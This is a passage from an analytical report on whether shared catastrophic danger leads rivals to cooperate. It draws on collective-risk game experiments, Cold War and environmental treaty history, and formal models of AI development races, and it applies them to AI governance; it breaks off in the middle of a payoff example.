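Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater, as the common-enemy effect predicts. But at a risk of 10 per cent, groups that paid nothing did better on average than groups that reached the target, so refusing to pay at that level was not a failure to cooperate. Groups were clearly better off cooperating only when the risk was 90 per cent, and even then half of them missed the target, though they came close.

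Milinski and colleagues concluded that it would help to convince people that failure was very likely to cause them grave personal losses. This seems to contradict Weisel and Zultan, who found that a threat to the individual reduced cooperation. The results probably differ because Milinski's players could protect themselves only by helping the group reach its target, whereas a player in Weisel and Zultan's conflict game always earned more by keeping the money.

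In a later collective-risk experiment, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when the players came from different cultures. Talking did not change the committed free riders, but it helped willing players carry on when their group had fallen behind.

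### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much money would keep them safe, but countries and companies seldom do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this uncertainty on 400 students, in groups of ten, at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

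Suppose the threshold is 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine students buy their share, the tenth pays €6 for 15 chips, gets €0.75 of it back and avoids losing €15. Buying is worthwhile only if the others buy too, so this is an assurance game. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely. Each chip after the 100th then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. With the usual €0.05 return, the student gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but each student would rather somebody else bought it, so uncertainty has turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

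The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip reduces the risk. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a chip lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, who should therefore buy it. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chip is worth only €0.80. In theory, buying stops being worthwhile once the range reaches just under 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and 500 students. The table combines results from the two papers, with ten groups in each condition.

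| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15 | 8 | 98% |
| 150, known | €10 to €20 | 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 18% |
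| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 25% |

When students knew the threshold, nearly every group succeeded, and in each of the two that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, they proposed higher targets, 166 chips on average, but bought 77. Many of them used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Where the loss was €15, both papers report the same figures for the known threshold and the widest range, so they probably share those groups and should not count as independent confirmations.

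Groups that knew the threshold for catastrophe to within a range of 20 chips did no better at avoiding it than groups given a range of 100. This suggests that better knowledge of a danger may not help until it is much better. If there is a level of AI capability beyond which people lose control, research that narrows estimates of that level only a little might not change how developers behave.

But the position of the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would make each chip worth €1.05 to its buyer even in the widest range, and full cooperation would become stable, though they did not test this. An AI catastrophe would be a far greater loss than €15, but slowing down would also be a far greater sacrifice than buying a poker chip, and the dividing line depends on the ratio between the two.

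Not knowing the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but the students always knew it would be at least €10, more than enough to justify contributing. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all face a more basic uncertainty, and they are unlikely to agree on the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the probability of its possible values. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

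According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they are unsure where it is, than when there is no threshold. However, they perhaps don't cooperate enough to avoid crossing it.

### From students to companies and states

Most participants in the laboratory games were students playing for tens of euros or dollars. Barclay and Benard argue that such games are meant to test a theory, not to predict how much people elsewhere will cooperate. They expect the same general effects wherever the same incentives apply, so the results carry over to AI only as far as the incentives match.

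In some ways, real incentives are worse for cooperation than those in the experiments. A student who lets the others pay for safety saves only a few euros, while a developer or nation that races alone could gain far more. Of the games with a common danger, only Barclay and Benard's offered a prize for holding back money, and competing for it reduced cooperation. The players also trusted the experimenters about the rules and could add up everyone's contributions afterwards, whereas rival governments have no such referee.

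Incentives outside the laboratory are better in other ways. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played the game for real only once, and their pledges were not binding. States meet repeatedly and can penalise those who stay out of an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such measures because fear of an uncertain danger is not enough. Group size also helps, since the leading AI developers are closer in number to the six students in each of Milinski's groups than to the nearly 200 countries in the climate talks. Milinski told Inter Press Service, a news agency, that cooperation falls as groups get larger, and he worried that only half of his small, well-informed groups had succeeded.

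Silva and Mace make a more general objection, citing several studies in which people's behaviour in economic games did not match their behaviour outside them. Their own results in Belfast contradict the laboratory finding that conflict makes groups more cooperative. But those results concern groups in conflict rather than rivals facing a catastrophic threshold, which would be hard to study in a field experiment.

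The closest real-world case is climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg note that governments agreed in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord to keep warming below 2 °C, then made pledges that virtually guaranteed they would miss that goal, much as the students proposed 166 chips and bought 77. The resemblance is suggestive, but governments had other reasons to promise too little, including the cost of cutting emissions and disputes over who should pay. Those reasons would have held them back even if they had known exactly where the danger began.

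## When have rival states cooperated against a shared danger?

Since 1941, rival governments have faced several shared dangers, including a common enemy in war, the atomic bomb, germ weapons, smallpox, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. These episodes differ in who recognised the danger, how long the rivals took to agree, what besides fear helped them, and whether competition stopped, shrank or moved elsewhere.

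### An enemy from outside

The closest historical match to the alien invasion Reagan imagined is the alliance of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States against Nazi Germany. Germany threatened Britain and the Soviet Union well before they worked together. In the summer of 1939, British, French and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a joint defence, partly because Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory. Stalin then signed a pact with Hitler, and for almost two years the Soviet Union sold Germany oil and grain. Britain and the Soviet Union could each still hope that Germany would attack the other instead.

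The Soviet Union could no longer hope that Germany would spare it after the German invasion of 22 June 1941. Within three weeks it had signed an agreement with Britain in which both promised to help each other and not to make a separate peace. The United States, which entered the war that December, supplied the Soviet Union with goods worth about $11 billion under Lend-Lease, its programme for equipping the countries that fought Germany and its allies. Shared danger brought Britain and the Soviet Union together, but only when neither could expect Germany to spare it.

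The Allies went on competing during the Second World War. Britain and the United States developed the atomic bomb together without telling the Soviet Union, but Soviet spies found out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a historical study written with AI in mind, describes how trust fell from 1945 onwards. The Allies quarrelled over Poland, Romania and Germany, and later over Iran, where the Soviet Union missed a deadline in early 1946 for withdrawing its troops. President Truman's cancellation of Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union may also have hardened attitudes in Moscow.

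The theory of by-product mutualism predicts this kind of ending, since the allies had little reason to keep helping each other once Germany was beaten. But victory also created new disputes, because the allies now had to decide who would control the countries Germany had occupied. Their political systems had also been at odds since 1917.

### The Baruch Plan

Scientists saw the danger of a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating joint control. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

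After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, fear of the bomb spread to the public and to many officials. Ideas that would have seemed naive a year earlier became government policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the technology was spectacular and because people who had just lived through a terrible war felt that ordinary politics had failed.

The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. Because they doubted that inspectors could catch every secret bomb project, they proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility. Countries could still operate power plants under licence. The authority would spread its facilities among several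 countries so that no country would suddenly be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also hoped to treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a weapon, but this turned out to be unworkable.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made important changes to the report. His plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment that might include atomic attack, and left mining and refining to private companies. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, during which the United States would give up nothing comparable.

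The secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, pointed out the weakness of this offer. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium resources and of its scientific progress, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. A few days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

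That December, ten members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

People still disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study from the 1970s, called it an early and serious attempt at control. The historian Shane Maddock regards it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe's account is consistent with both views, because the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed it could work, while Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States gave up nothing substantial. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating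 mainly to sway world opinion.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One was the order of the steps, since any sequence leaves somebody exposed partway through. Another was inspection. The United States needed enough access to the Soviet Union to be sure it had no secret bomb project, but Stalin considered such access itself a threat to his country.

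The governments were also less frightened than the scientists. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and few looked more than a decade ahead. Stalin apparently did not fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and he had committed to building his own. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The case therefore only partly tests whether seeing a danger makes rivals cooperate, because the decision-makers did not see it clearly.

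Some differences between the bomb and AI make agreement on AI look harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI development, that the dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city, and that AI has no clear point beyond which more of it stops being useful in war. By contrast, a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. But they also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn a lesson from 1946, that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

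### The missile crisis and the treaties that followed

Sixteen years after Baruch's speech, the two governments came close to the war he had warned about. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

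American and Soviet leaders had felt the danger themselves during the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments quickly agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It cost little, gave neither side an advantage, and made each side safer by letting the other reach it in an emergency. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 has been compared to the hotline.

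The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958, but could not agree on how many inspections each country would accept on its own soil. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad.

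Fear of war helped bring about the treaty, and so did public worry in the United States and many other countries about radioactive fallout from open-air tests. The treaty removed most of the fallout and allowed both sides to keep developing weapons. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing.

The arsenals kept growing too. The numbers below are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* (CNDP is an Indian coalition against nuclear weapons).

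| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1961 | 24,126 | 2,471 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 |
| 1964 | 31,056 | 5,221 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 |

The Soviet Union added about 850 warheads in the year before the crisis and between 900 and 1,000 in each of the next three years, so the crisis and the treaties had no visible effect on its build-up. The number of warheads the United States added fell each year, from nearly 5,000 in 1960 to about 3,300 in 1962 and about 900 in 1965, but this decline had begun before the crisis.

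The warhead estimates are imprecise because the Soviet Union published no figures. The American ones are probably a little high, because the US Defense Department's count, reproduced in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The world total kept rising until 1986, when it was about 70,300.

A defender of the 1963 agreements could say that they made accidental war less likely, though they were never meant to reduce arsenals. The defender could add that the practice in negotiating helped the two governments agree to limit some nuclear weapons in 1972. This is plausible, though nobody can show how many warheads the superpowers would have built without the agreements. The warhead numbers do show that the rivals kept competing after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

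### The ban on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention went further than the test ban, because it prohibited a whole class of weapon. A British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons gained momentum in 1969, when President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but changed its position in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

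Governments had good reason to fear biological weapons that could spread out of control, but the United States also had little to lose by giving them up. Its nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Giving up germ weapons also made it harder for poorer countries to justify acquiring them. The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to sign because it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

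The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was beginning a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme as it signed, and the programme became by far the largest that any country has run. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* dates a new phase to about 1972, when the Soviet leadership decided to use genetic engineering to create more dangerous strains.

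Western governments suspected Moscow of cheating, especially after anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, but could not prove it. After a Soviet scientist defected in 1989, Britain and the United States formally accused Moscow. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, brought a draft reply to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, who said he knew none of it was true. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

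Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, has said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. If they did, the convention failed partly for a reason that an assurance game can fail. Without inspections, even a government willing to give up its weapons could not be sure that the other had done so. Whether Soviet leaders acted from mistrust or wanted an advantage, they did not match American restraint and continued their weapons work in secret laboratories.

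### The joint campaign against smallpox

The campaign against smallpox was probably the fullest cooperation between the superpowers during the Cold War. Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine for the campaign while it was hiding a biological weapons programme.

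Worldwide smallpox eradication took a long time to win support. The Canadian head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed it in 1953, but the United States considered it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had left the WHO, as the Science History Institute's *Political Ills* explains. In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed it again. His country had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still came across its borders with countries such as Iran and Afghanistan.

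*A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) describes how rivalry first obstructed the campaign against smallpox and later helped it. The United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria. The Soviet Union had no role in that campaign, and Soviet officials suspected it was a bid for American influence. Zhdanov's proposal to eradicate smallpox was a Soviet attempt to lead in international health, and the United States showed little enthusiasm for it. The WHO adopted the goal but provided almost no money. For several years the programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for most of the world's poorer countries.

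By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing, largely because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. American experts now thought smallpox was a better target, because it did not infect animals and a good vaccine existed. The Vietnam War was damaging the United States' reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show that the United States cared about them. In May 1965 he announced support for eradicating smallpox within a decade. The WHO began a properly funded campaign in 1967, and the world's last natural case occurred in 1977.

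The American position on the smallpox campaign changed between 1958 and 1965 because helping had become more politically valuable. Smallpox had not become more dangerous to the superpowers, so greater fear cannot explain the change. Johnson's officials told foreign audiences that the campaign rose above the Cold War, and told anti-communists at home that disease and poverty bred communism.

The division of labour suited both countries. The smallpox campaign cost about $98 million. The United States gave $25 million of this directly and was also the WHO's largest donor, while the Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. Neither would have wanted the other to take the credit, so the WHO took it. Top politicians on both sides paid little attention after approving the campaign, which left health officials free to work together. Donald Henderson, the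 American doctor who ran the programme, quietly handled quality problems with Soviet vaccine to avoid embarrassing Moscow. Manela thinks Henderson's memoirs make the partnership sound smoother than it was, but has no doubt that it needed both countries.

The comparison with AI is limited because eradicating smallpox did not require either superpower to give up anything it valued, and a country did not fall behind in the Cold War by vaccinating its people. The partnership also did not cover all work on smallpox. Alibek later wrote that the Soviet germ weapons programme had turned the virus into a weapon.

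### Why ozone succeeded where climate has not

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs thirteen years later, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Scientists now expect the layer to recover around the middle of this century.

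Substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies worried that the United States alone would restrict CFCs and leave them at a disadvantage, so they had reason to want rules that also covered their European competitors. After the protocol, chemical companies competed to sell the replacements.

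CFC substitutes do not explain why poor countries with growing demand for refrigerators also joined. The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the poker-chip experiments with Dannenberg, gives most of the credit to the treaty's incentives. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) describes how richer countries paid developing countries' costs of complying, while members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. The threat of trade restrictions was so credible that members never had to punish anyone for breaking the rules.

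An example with invented numbers shows how such a treaty can enforce itself. Suppose ten countries use CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 4, but makes all ten countries better off by 1 by protecting the ozone layer. If all ten give up CFCs, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because any one country would do better by continuing to use CFCs, which would save it 4 and lose it only 1.

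Now suppose that treaty members stop trading with non-members, and that a country loses 0.5 for each partner it can no longer trade with. If nine countries have joined, the tenth would lose 4.5 in trade and 1 in protection by staying out, which is more than the 4 it would save, so it joins. If only three have joined, a country would lose 1.5 in trade by staying out but 3 in trade with the six other non-members by joining, so it stays out. A country gains by joining once eight of the other nine are members. If the members also pay each newcomer 2, six are enough. Trade restrictions turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and payments reduce the number of other members a country needs to see before it joins.

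The first countries to join would still suffer until enough others followed. The protocol therefore came into force only after at least eleven countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances.

India behaved much as the example predicts. It was planning to expand CFC production and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It changed its mind in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking as more countries signed and because members were offering to pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* from Inside Climate News.

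In Barrett's account, three other features of the protocol mattered. The limits were permanent instead of lasting only a few years. They covered consumption as well as production, so that factories could not avoid them by moving to another country. Developing countries had obligations from the start, though with more time to meet them.

Barrett describes compliance with the Montreal Protocol as near-perfect, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. In 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the reports. The episode counts partly in the protocol's favour, because scientists were able to detect the violation from distant measuring stations.

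Cass Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts less weight on treaty design than Barrett does. He attributes the different American responses to ozone and climate to perceived costs and benefits. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country acted, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change looked like a bad deal by comparison. Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein played down the differences between the two problems, relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis and overlooked other motives governments may have.

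Economists disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol changed anything. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that it largely formalized cuts that countries would have made anyway in their own interest. Others compared emissions under the treaty with what countries had been on course to emit acting alone, and found that it had a real effect. These views conflict less if they apply to different countries. Sunstein's explanation fits the United States, which had reason to act alone, while Barrett's fits India, which did not.

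Climate agreements have lacked both advantages. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, and none did.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply and still require deep cuts. Any one of these is easy if the treaty neglects the others. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average, and only for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States stayed out, and China and India joined but had no cuts to make. Canada promised to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 25 per cent above it,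 and Canada faced no serious penalty.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

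Copying these trade restrictions for climate is difficult because nearly all traded goods cause some carbon emissions, while only a few contained CFCs. Calculating a fair charge for each product would be hard, and Barrett worried that countries might see harsh trade restrictions as illegitimate or doubt that anyone would enforce them. The European Union nevertheless began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement in January 2026.

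Barrett recommended a separate climate agreement for each gas or industry, enforced by the means that suited it best. He suggested starting with hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced some CFCs, because the Montreal Protocol already provided a model. Governments did almost exactly this in 2016, when they added hydrofluorocarbons to the protocol. By contrast, the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has no penalties. India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before signing, and Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

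### What the successes have in common

| Case | Danger, and who recognised it | Time to agreement | What helped besides fear | What happened to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime alliance, 1941–45 | German conquest; British and Soviet leaders | Three weeks after the invasion of the Soviet Union | American supplies; no hope of being spared | Eased during the war, then returned |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nuclear arms race; scientists, then the public | None reached | Scientists' prestige; hopes for the new United Nations | Grew |
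| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Nuclear war and fallout; both leaders | Eight and nine months after the crisis | Violations easy to detect; underground tests still allowed | Tests moved underground; arsenals grew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ warfare; Britain, then the United States | Two and a half years after Nixon's decision | Little military value to the United States; no inspections | Continued in secret on the Soviet side |
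| Smallpox campaign, 1958–77 | Smallpox; Soviet officials, then American experts | Seven years to American support, nine to proper funding | Low cost; a vaccine; the WHO to take the credit | Continued, and helped the campaign |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss; chemists | Thirteen years after the first warning | Substitutes, trade restrictions and payments | Moved to the market for substitutes |

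A worse danger does not reliably produce more cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together most closely, and for longest, against smallpox, which by then barely threatened either of them. Nuclear war was a greater danger to both, but after the Cuban missile crisis they agreed only on a communications link and a limit on where they tested nuclear weapons.

How much states had to give up to cooperate explains the pattern better. Curing or preventing disease in poor countries cost little, and CFCs were a small part of any economy. The test ban left both sides free to build whatever weapons they liked. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, required one government to give up a weapon that it thought might win a war and the other to give up the chance of getting one. De Jaegher and Hoyer's models fit this explanation, since the effect of a danger in them depends on the cost of defending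 against it. The wartime alliance is the exception, because cooperation required enormous sacrifices from everyone, but the enemy was already attacking and refusing to fight would have led to greater losses.

In the agreements that lasted, cheating was also hard to hide or not worth the trouble. Radioactive debris from an open-air test drifts across borders, where other countries can measure it. A government that secretly neglected smallpox would only have harmed its own people, and its neighbours would eventually have noticed the outbreaks. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, cheating was easy to hide, and the Soviet leadership considered it useful.

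How much of this applies to AI depends on what an agreement would cover. A government that expects the most capable systems to decide who dominates the next century will see a general halt much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. A ban on one dangerous use, or a promise to report accidents, would require much less of governments and has more in common with the 1963 agreements. Like those agreements, it would also allow the race to continue.

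### The cases that nobody remembers

Six famous cases are a poor sample. People remember the missile crisis partly because treaties followed it, and they seldom hear about dangers that led to no cooperation. On 9 November 1979, American military computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Neither event led to an agreement, and the Soviet authorities kept the second one secret for years, so it could hardly have brought the two sides together.

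A list of failures would also include the talks of 1939 and the smallpox proposal of 1953, both remembered only because something later succeeded. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, only the one against smallpox has succeeded. This is a rough guide to the odds in one field, but a weaker measure of cooperation than it seems. The malaria campaign had plenty of international support and failed largely because insects adapted.

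Forgetting can also make cooperation look less common than it is. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to warn each other of accidents that could send radiation across borders. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding or harassing each other. Few people remember either agreement, because people write little about agreements that work. The most serious gap in the record, however, makes cooperation look more common than it is, because if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it as a failure.

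The cases are also not independent, because five of the six depended mainly on relations between Washington and Moscow, and the same people and fears recur in several of them. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early history of nuclear control as a single observation that one chance event, such as Stalin dying in 1945, could have changed. They recommend learning more from how officials reasoned and misjudged each other than from how things turned out.

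A fairer test would be to list the dangers that rivals knew they shared, without looking at the results, and then count how often they cooperated. Even that would miss dangers that governments kept to themselves. The six cases show that bitter rivals can cooperate and what has accompanied their cooperation, but they are not enough to estimate how likely it is to happen again.

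## Does a greater risk of catastrophe slow an AI race?

The six historical cases can't show what a worse danger does when nothing else changes. In a mathematical model, a researcher can raise the danger and keep everything else the same. De Jaegher and Hoyer's defence games do this, but in those games a player who stays at home wins nothing from the other. Models of AI races add a prize for finishing first. They reach different conclusions about whether a worse danger slows the race, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what one side can achieve by holding back.

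### The first models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

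A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the stable level of precautions for *n* teams with enmity *e* is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 for full precautions. Two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity take half the possible precautions, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because natural differences in ability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

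Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because a leader who sees a competitor close behind takes fewer precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualified this result with a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. In that model, public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge, because states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less.

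Armstrong and colleagues always give a disaster the value 0, so they don't examine what happens when it gets worse, but the effect can be worked out from their scale. Suppose a team values its own victory at 10, a competitor's at 0 and a disaster at −10. Compared with winning, losing to the competitor is half as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −90 instead, enmity falls to 0.1. For two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster then drops from 50 per cent to zero. A worse disaster makes the teams more careful here because each team's precautions determine the risk if that team wins.

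Each team in that model chooses once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

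In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind holds off, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster falls at each of these two thresholds. Conversely, making a technology slightly safer can tempt states to use it too early, an effect the paper calls risk compensation and which also occurs when drivers with better brakes go faster.

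Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderate adversary doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. A highly hostile laggard that isn't far behind uses the technology before fully understanding it, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. When several outcomes are stable, the paper reports the safest one. In some middle cases, states hold back only if they expect each other to, so the race could go much worse than the paper's figures suggest.

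### How bad a catastrophe is, and how much one racer changes its likelihood

"Greater risk" can mean two different things, which a simple example separates. Suppose A and B, which could be companies or states, can each race or hold back. Without a catastrophe, a side that races alone gains 10, and if both race, each expects to gain 5 because either could win. A side that holds back gains nothing, whatever the other does. If either side races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and makes each side lose 100.

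| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −20, −12 |
| A races | −12, −20 | −16, −16 |

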